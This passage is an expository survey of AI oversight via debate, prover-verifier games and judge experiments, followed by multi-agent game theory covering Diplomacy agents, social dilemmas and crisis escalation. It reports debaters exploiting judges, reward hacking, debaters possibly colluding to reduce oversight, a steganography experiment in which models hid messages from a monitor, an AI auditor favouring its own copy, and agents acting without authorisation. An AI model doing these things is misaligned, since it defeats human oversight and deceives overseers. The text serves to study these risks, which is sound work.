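Reports also become more useful if the overseer can check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a party can withhold information but not lie. Suppose the agent can show a log that proves what its job needs, and the overseer knows that the log exists. An agent whose job needs 0.9 will show it. The overseer will then take silence as a sign of a smaller job, so an agent that needs 0.8 will show its log too, and eventually only agents with the smallest jobs will have nothing to gain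 from disclosure. This reasoning fails if the overseer doesn't know what evidence to ask for, but a second AI system with opposed interests might point out that evidence.

### Debate as a zero-sum game with a human judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the adviser an opponent. Two AI systems each answer the same question, and may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and the designers train both debaters by self-play. After training, they can use the answers without running the debates.

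AI debate deliberately returns to the classical model of a two-player zero-sum game. Few problems have this form, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges, so the designers create it by choosing the rewards. The debaters don't have to care about the human's interests, only about winning. Whether this leads to honest answers depends on whether Irving and colleagues are right in their central claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

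"AI safety via debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might favour Bali at first, Alaska after Alice's objection and Bali again after Bob's reply, so the debate should continue until the losing side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. A debater that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses because it has abandoned its original answer.

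All possible debates form a game tree. The debaters search it for good statements, and the judge acts as the evaluation function by scoring the position where they stop. The judge doesn't have to follow the rest of the tree, just as a novice who can't judge a single move by AlphaZero can still count the score at the end of a game of Go. But as in chess, an opponent can exploit errors in the evaluation, and training rewards each debater for steering towards the judge's mistakes.

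### How a short debate can settle a large question

Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The rules require her to split her total between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob challenges the second claim, so she has to split that range too. She claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob again challenges the second claim, and she claims one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. After a final challenge, she has to name either 14 or 15 as prime, and the judge can check that neither is.

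The judge only has to add small numbers and test one number at the end. Twenty splits would be enough for the primes below about a million. If Alice gives the correct total at the start, Bob has no winning challenge, so honesty is her best strategy.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Let $H$ be a judge of this kind, which returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. Alice wins a debate with optimal play if

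$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1,$$

meaning that she has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until she wins. With payoffs of 0 and 1, this is ordinary minimax, where "there exists" takes a maximum and "for all" takes a minimum.

A judge who only checks a single answer can handle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited.

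The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. It also assumes that the designers can choose a judge to suit the problem, and that this judge never misapplies its rule. Human judges and trained AI systems don't meet any of these assumptions exactly, and Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels, chosen with Monte Carlo tree search. They could select misleading pixels but could not lie about them, so this was a form of verifiable disclosure. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen in debate. With four pixels, its accuracy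 rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

For these results, the dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance. When it could win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Fixing the claim in advance means the honest debater has only one claim to refute, which is also why Alice isn't allowed to switch her answer to Hawaii.

### Obfuscated arguments

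In the example with 16 numbers, Bob could always find the false half. Now suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know the claim is false. Alice divides the range of possible factors into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to name an interval that does, but to find one he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If he picks one of a thousand intervals at random, he will almost certainly pick one that Alice is right about.

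*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the factoring example to explain the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which Alice can easily build an argument with a flaw that neither she nor Bob can locate. The judge cannot side with Bob just because he says there must be a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument. In earlier experiments, human debaters built such arguments about physics questions, so the problem does not depend on cryptography.

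The complexity theorem avoids this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and could therefore factor the number. In practice, the debaters are about equally capable, and finding a flaw can be far harder than hiding one.

### Doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate

One way to let the honest side win without unlimited computing time is to make one debater, Alice, write out her whole argument in steps that a human could check. The debate remains zero-sum, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that, for suitable problems, the side arguing for the correct answer then has the higher expected payoff even if its computing time is limited.

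The drawback, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, is that an argument a human could check may be too long to write down, even when an AI system can reach the same conclusion in a few steps that it can check itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large change to a software project, where the AI would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

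The prover-estimator protocol, like the original debate, examines only one line of argument. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a human can judge one directly.

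Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In the original debate, Bob finds it only 10% of the time. Here he gives each subclaim a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, so on average she gets

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

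She gains nothing by hiding a flaw she cannot find herself. If she knew all ten subclaims were true, she would gain 0.1 every time.

However, Bob can misuse the same tactic against a correct argument. If all ten subclaims must be true, he can say that exactly one of them is false and that he doesn't know which. He then gives each subclaim a 90% probability, which is only 10 percentage points too low, but his claim implies that Alice's conclusion is certainly false. The protocol compensates by increasing the rewards each round, so that an honest Alice eventually wins back what she lost earlier.

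How much larger they have to be depends on how stable the argument is. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has $\rho = 10$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such a chain with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are.

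The paper proves that an honest prover wins on average against any estimator if it has a stable argument and can answer the argument's subclaims. It also proves that an honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's payoff, even when the argument is unstable and obfuscated. If a correct answer has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it, which makes debate less useful but not less safe. An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors found and corrected the error.

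The guarantees are still a long way from practice. With $\rho = 4$ and a depth of three in the paper's notation, the theorem guarantees an honest prover a payoff of only $1/4^4 = 1/256$. The estimator's error, $\eta$, must be smaller than this payoff to distinguish an honest prover from a dishonest one. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with $2^{3q}/\eta^2$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. With five subclaims and $\eta$ below $1/256$, that factor exceeds two billion. This is only an upper bound, so a trained estimator might need far less computation, but no experiment in the paper tests that.

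### Prover-verifier games

A different approach is to train an AI system to give answers that are easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes a solution, and a weaker model (the verifier) judges whether it is correct. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) studies a version in which training rewards "helpful" provers for correct solutions that convince the verifier and "sneaky" provers for incorrect solutions that do the same. The verifier learns from the solutions of both. Its interests align with the helpful prover's and conflict with the sneaky prover's.

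The paper tested this on grade-school maths and found a tension between a model's performance and the legibility of its solutions, meaning how easily someone can check them. Its training method needs known correct answers, and the paper calls for methods that need few or none. This limitation matters because oversight is hardest on questions whose answers nobody knows. Legible reasoning can still reach a false conclusion, although it should make errors easier to find.

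### Experiments with AI judges

In early experiments, debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this setup debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong. But in 2024 work that gave the judge and debaters the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the original benefit probably came from debaters quoting useful passages, and that part of the benefit doesn't show that debate helps a judge evaluate reasoning.

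In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the harder case, where the judge sees the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A proposer gave a solution and argued for it, a critic decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

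| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone: debater, judge | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 |

The two smallest changes were not statistically significant. A simpler prompt halved the gain in the top row, to 7.3 points. When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions.

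Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked much less often once a critic had spoken. A large gap in problem-solving ability wasn't enough on its own, as the first three rows show. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

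Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. This fits poorly with the complexity argument, in which debate gets its power from many rounds of replies. But the debaters had not been trained to debate, and longer exchanges may matter more for debaters that have.

According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found in a 2026 experiment that training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate reduced reward hacking, which is earning a high score without doing the task properly, compared with training on an AI judge's feedback alone.

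### Experiments with human judges

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

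Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. In the consultancy condition, it did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). A weighted vote among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

This is evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but an error rate above 40% is far too high for decisions with serious consequences, and guessing at random would give 50%. The participants who read debates also started ten points below those in the consultancy condition and finished nine points above them, so much of the difference in improvement comes from their lower starting point.

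AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. When the judges were not prompted to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges who were right changed their minds more often than those who were wrong, even when the ones who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

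In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks could sway a human judge. They created debates about four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use a trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for being right.

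The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They worked for either side, so they did not favour the one arguing for the truth. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

Two features of the design probably make the effect look larger than it would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one AI judge in the intended direction. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the trick, which debate relies on opponents to do. But nobody had trained these debaters to persuade, and training over thousands of debates would reinforce even a trick that gained a few percentage points.

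Carro and colleagues' results suggest using several judges, which Irving and colleagues had also proposed. This helps most if the judges make different mistakes. If they share a bias, a debater only has to learn to exploit that bias, and a majority vote gives no protection.

### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the researchers tried to measure how much weaker an overseer can be than the system it oversees. They treated oversight as a game and gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent, using the Elo system from chess. An overseer with rating $E_G$ beats an opponent with rating $E_H$ with probability

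$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent has a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected skill in a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise in a straight line and level off once it plays as well as possible.

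In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge won by picking the correct one. More capable judges did better on three of four question sets, while more capable debaters were no better at making the judge choose wrongly. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a judge can resist a strong dishonest debater facing a weak honest one, because a stronger pair of debaters also includes a stronger honest debater.

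Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a weak overseer could supervise a much stronger system through a chain, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed. With a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of finding a hidden traitor), 10.0% for spotting planted flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt.

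Debate's lead over the other games is misleading, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. At a gap of 400 points, debate's estimated success rate is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing, and it approaches 50% as the gap grows. The models in the experiments spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations.

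Extra steps help only if the game favours the overseer enough. Suppose the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability, and skill at the game rises one for one with general ability on both sides. If equally able players have equal chances, a single step succeeds 9.1% of the time, while two steps of 200 points both succeed only 5.8% of the time. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, the success rate is 50% with one step, 57.7% with two and 52.0% with four.

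The calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes that a model that has passed one check can be trusted to perform the next. It also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues note that advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge. The designers can make the rewards zero-sum, but if the debaters develop a shared goal beyond winning, such as reducing oversight, their interests are no longer fully opposed.

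## AI agents facing other agents in mixed-motive games

When AI agents from different developers negotiate, trade or share resources on behalf of different people, they usually have something to gain from cooperating but still compete over who benefits most. The designers of an AI debate can make two systems' interests opposed by choosing the rewards, but nobody has that control over these agents.

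Self-play can fail in mixed-motive games because an agent may learn a strategy that works only with copies of itself. This can happen even if the agent reaches an equilibrium, which would protect it in a two-player zero-sum game.

### Conventions that other players do not follow

Suppose two allies, one north of a town and one south, want to capture it. One has to attack while the other supports the attack. Each gets 1 if exactly one of them attacks and 0 otherwise. In one training run, two copies of an agent learn that the northern player attacks. In another run, they learn that the southern player does. Each agent succeeds every time with its copy, but if an agent from the first run plays north and one from the second plays south, both attack and both get 0.

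A complex game may need many such conventions. If it needs ten, and each is equally likely to go either way, two separately trained agents agree on all ten in only one of 1,024 cases. Longer training doesn't help, because each agent is already playing an equilibrium.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, showed that models trained on different conventions can fail to coordinate. They fine-tuned one language model on the American rule of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian rule of pulling left. Together, these models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40.

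### How self-play fared in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player wins by controlling 18 of them. Everyone submits orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's unit, but only if the two orders match exactly. The scores always add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum across all seven players, but any two can still gain together at the others' expense.

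In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play on no-press Diplomacy, a version of the game without conversation. In a two-player variant, DORA beat top human players with an average luck-adjusted score of 78%. But an opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of games in the same variant, so DORA, like KataGo, was both superhuman and highly exploitable.

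In the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another. An agent as strong as its opponents would average 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| Single agent | Its six opponents | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
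| Agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

The last two rows are about the same agent, so no single number describes its strength. The two DORA runs differed only in their random starting points, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the runs had probably reached different equilibria.

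Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) later organised a tournament, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, in which DORA played 50 games against people. Each game had one agent and six humans. DORA's average score was 13%, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. That is roughly an average result, so its tactics were still useful, but it was far less dominant than in the two-player game.

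### Search anchored to human play

An agent that simply imitates people shares their conventions, but it usually plays worse than the people it imitates. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with search. In their method, called piKL, each player $i$ maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\sum_a \pi_i(a)\ln\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}.$$

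The first term is the player's expected payoff. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the player's policy $\pi_i$ departs from an anchor policy $\tau_i$ learned from human games. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this departure matters. If $Q(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ given the other players' policies, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$.

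Suppose people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time. The familiar move is worth 1 and the unusual one 2. With $\lambda = 1$, their scores are $0.9e^1 = 2.45$ and $0.1e^2 = 0.74$, so the agent plays the unusual move 23% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the scores are $0.9e^5 = 134$ and $0.1e^{10} = 2{,}203$, and it plays the unusual move 94% of the time.

The two moves become equally likely when the unusual one is better by $\lambda\ln 9$, or about $2.2\lambda$. The weight therefore determines how much better an unusual move has to be before the agent favors it over the one humans usually make. Since each player's payoffs depend on the others' policies, the search repeats the calculation for every player until the predictions stop changing.

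Anchoring can make an agent stronger and more human-like. Jacob and colleagues found that adding tree search to a policy learned from human chess games raised its accuracy at predicting the moves of players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. The gain is small, but some settings that predicted people better also won over 90% of games against the original policy. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and played much better.

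The 2022 tournament tested Diplodocus, an agent that used anchored search during self-play. It models other players as ranging from strongly human-like to nearly payoff-maximising, but chooses most of its own moves with a low weight on human-like play. Two versions averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third. Their standard errors were 4 percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues did not claim that they were better than the best humans. An agent trained only to respond as well as possible to the imitation model averaged 23%. It may have learned to rely on blunders that the imitation model makes and real players avoid.

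Anchoring depends on a large record of human play. AI agents in a new kind of market may have no human conventions to imitate, and their counterparts may be AI agents that don't follow human conventions.

### How Cicero combined search with conversation

In the full game of Diplomacy, players also negotiate in private between turns, and nothing binds them to what they say. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented Cicero, which played this version in 2022. It worked in four steps:

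1. An imitation model predicted each player's orders from the board and the conversation so far.
2. Anchored search adjusted these predictions towards orders that would benefit each player, then chose Cicero's own orders.
3. A language model wrote messages to fit Cicero's planned orders and the orders it wanted the recipient to give. Cicero considered only orders that the recipient might plausibly choose.
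4. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much to an enemy.

Cicero predicted players' moves without trying to classify their messages as honest or deceptive. When a player promised to retreat, the imitation model assigned a higher probability to a retreat, and the search then accounted for whether the player would gain by breaking the promise.

Cicero's language model learned from 12.9 million messages in human games. Experts judged 93% of a sample of Cicero's unfiltered messages to be consistent with its plan. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

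The conditions of those games helped Cicero somewhat. Its opponents did not know they were playing an AI, and negotiation turns lasted only five minutes, which left little time to notice odd messages. Cicero planned its conversations around the current turn and did not model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. Drabent describes a 2024 successor, Richelieu, that reviews its own games and writes down lessons for later ones instead of learning from human games. Richelieu did about as well as Cicero, but its developers did not test it against people.

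### When repetition sustains cooperation

A Diplomacy player who betrays an ally this turn may need that ally next turn. The repeated prisoner's dilemma isolates this incentive not to betray. As in the first section, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each round counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before, where $\delta$ is the discount factor. If rounds are equally valuable but the game may end after any round, $\delta$ is the probability of another round.

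Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets

$$3+3\delta+3\delta^2+\dots=\frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of $5+\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ge 5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 3\ge 5-4\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta\ge\tfrac12.$$

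At $\delta = 0.6$, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. At $\delta = 0.4$, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.67.

If both players know which round is last, the argument fails. Both defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to lose. Since they will defect in the last round regardless, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

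Cooperation also requires more patience when defections are hard to detect. If the other player notices a defection only with probability $q$, the condition becomes $\delta\ge 1/(1+q)$. With a 25% chance of detection, the discount factor has to be at least 0.8. Under permanent retaliation, a single accidental defection can also end cooperation. If each player defects by accident in 1% of rounds and the other always notices, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average. More forgiving strategies can recover from accidents, though an opponent may be able to exploit them.

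### The folk theorem and the selection problem

Permanent retaliation can support many other patterns of play. If a pattern of play gives each of two players an average payoff above its security value, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those same average payoffs, provided both players are patient enough. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it.

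In the prisoner's dilemma, the security value is 1. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Player 1 defects and Player 2 cooperates. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. When both follow it, Player 1 averages 4 and Player 2 averages 1.5. Player 2 has reason to accept this arrangement because 1.5 is more than 1, and it is an equilibrium when $\delta$ is above about 0.84. Mutual cooperation and permanent defection are also equilibria.

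The theorem therefore explains how cooperation can last but doesn't predict whether it will happen. The same selection problem arises in one-round bargaining. If two agents must divide 10 and get nothing when their demands exceed the total, every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium. Two agents that have each learned to demand 6 will fail to reach a deal.

Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners whose choices include some noise tend towards the risk-dominant equilibrium instead of the one with the highest payoffs. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either strategy. If players choose between permanent retaliation and always defecting, permanent retaliation is risk-dominant only when $\delta$ is above 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but noisy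 learners are likely to end up defecting.

More generally, starting to cooperate is worthwhile if a player believes that the other will follow the retaliation strategy with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1-\delta}{3\delta-1}.$$

This is 50% at $\delta = 0.6$, about 6% at 0.9 and 0.5% at 0.99. Long relationships therefore make it much less risky to cooperate first.

### Language-model agents in social dilemmas

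A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all do. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how cooperative language-model agents are in these games.

Some models cooperate more than people do. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares human data with results from five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When players' opponents kept changing, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes 100-round games in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were at least as cooperative as a typical human player. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving of opponents who rarely defected.

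High cooperation rates do not show that a model plays well. When opponents change, a player has little reason to fear retaliation. Under the payoffs used above, which may differ from those in the experiment, cooperating against people who cooperate 28.5% of the time earns an average of 0.86 per round, while defecting earns 2.14. A model that still cooperates 80% of the time may be playing generously, or it may be repeating a familiar moral about the prisoner's dilemma.

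Models from different developers also seem to behave differently. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises 2025 tournaments in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did very badly in hostile environments as a result. Anthropic's Claude adapted more flexibly. These models are now old, so the differences may not apply to their successors.

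Other results suggest that agents cooperate too little. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, cites the 2025 paper *Corrupted by Reasoning*, which reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. In these games, players contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, and a free-rider takes the benefit without contributing.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) tested seven open-weight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, in four social dilemmas. Copies of the same model played each other and knew there was about a 99% chance of another round. In the prisoner's dilemma above, such a high chance would make cooperation easy to sustain. But the paper reports that remembering more of the past made the agents less inclined to cooperate. This fits the theory poorly, because a player needs some memory to retaliate. A longer record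 may give an agent more old defections to react to.

In GovSim, a simulation that Hammond and colleagues describe, 15 models managed a shared fishing lake, a pasture or industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Agents in this task have to work out how much to take, rather than just choose between two labelled actions. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock is 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty the lake in the third. A group willing to cooperate can therefore still ruin the resource by misjudging how much it can take.

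The wording of a game can also affect how models play. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment in which models differed in how strongly they responded to context, such as whether a prompt presented the other player as a casual friend or a diplomatic partner. These descriptions don't change the mathematical game unless they alter the payoffs. The conflicting results may therefore come from differences in models, games or prompts. To test whether reasoning itself reduces cooperation, researchers would have to keep the model, game and wording fixed while varying how much the model reasons.

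### Escalation in crisis simulations

In simulated international crises, language models have looked much more aggressive than in many prisoner's dilemma experiments. A 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues tested five models. As *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, eight agents each controlled a different country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. The simulations began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All the models escalated, even from the neutral start, and none showed a lasting reduction in tension.

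*AI Arms and Influence* cites another 2024 experiment in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. The models' play was very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario but did not vary meaningfully with their opponents' characteristics. In its own simulated nuclear crises, *AI Arms and Influence* found newer models whose styles were strikingly similar to those in the 2025 tournaments.

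These results don't necessarily contradict the high cooperation rates. A prisoner's dilemma has explicit payoffs and an obvious cooperative action, whereas in a crisis simulation the model must infer what each country values. The model may draw on stories and histories in which crises usually get worse. Neither setting reliably predicts what an agent would do with real authority, but the contrast shows that a good score in one mixed-motive game is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

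### Conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents can fail. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions, as the driving models did. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome even though another possible outcome would leave some of them better off and none worse off. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as competing sellers keeping prices high.

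Conflict and collusion are opposite failures, but the same mathematics applies to both. If "cooperate" means charging a high price and "defect" means undercutting the other seller, then with the payoffs above, two sellers can sustain high prices at their customers' expense whenever $\delta$ is at least 1/2. Pricing algorithms make this easier because they react quickly. If a firm values profits a year from now at 90% of today's, its daily $\delta$ is 0.9997.

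Petrol stations in Germany began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. According to research cited by Hammond and colleagues, adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. They consider this strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. The algorithms did not need to communicate or intend to break the law, so a regulator looking for messages between firms might find nothing.

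Agents that do communicate may hide their messages. In a 2024 experiment, one language model tried to pass a secret to another through innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored the text. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and GPT-2 not at all. Success rates rose significantly when the communicating models shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked. Much stronger models exist now, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

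Copies of one model may be able to cooperate without communicating. Some decision theorists argue that an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. In a single prisoner's dilemma, suppose the other agent makes the same choice with probability $s$. An agent that reasons this way expects $3s$ from cooperating and $s + 5(1-s)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $s$ is at least 5/7, or about 71%. Other theorists object that defecting is still better because the agent's choice does not cause the other's. If AI agents do reason this way, copies could avoid conflict with each other, but an AI auditor could also be lenient toward a copy of itself.

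Payments between agents can also support either useful cooperation or collusion. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma commits to paying the other 2.5 for cooperating. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2.5 instead of 5, and cooperating against a defector yields 2.5 instead of 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and the payments cancel when both cooperate. Two sellers could use the same scheme to enforce a high price. Hammond and colleagues noted in early 2025 that researchers had tested methods for learning such incentives only in fairly simple environments, with no real transfer to language-model agents.

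Whether an operator should encourage its agents to cooperate depends on who else their cooperation affects. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, a group of agents worked together in a way their operator had not authorised.
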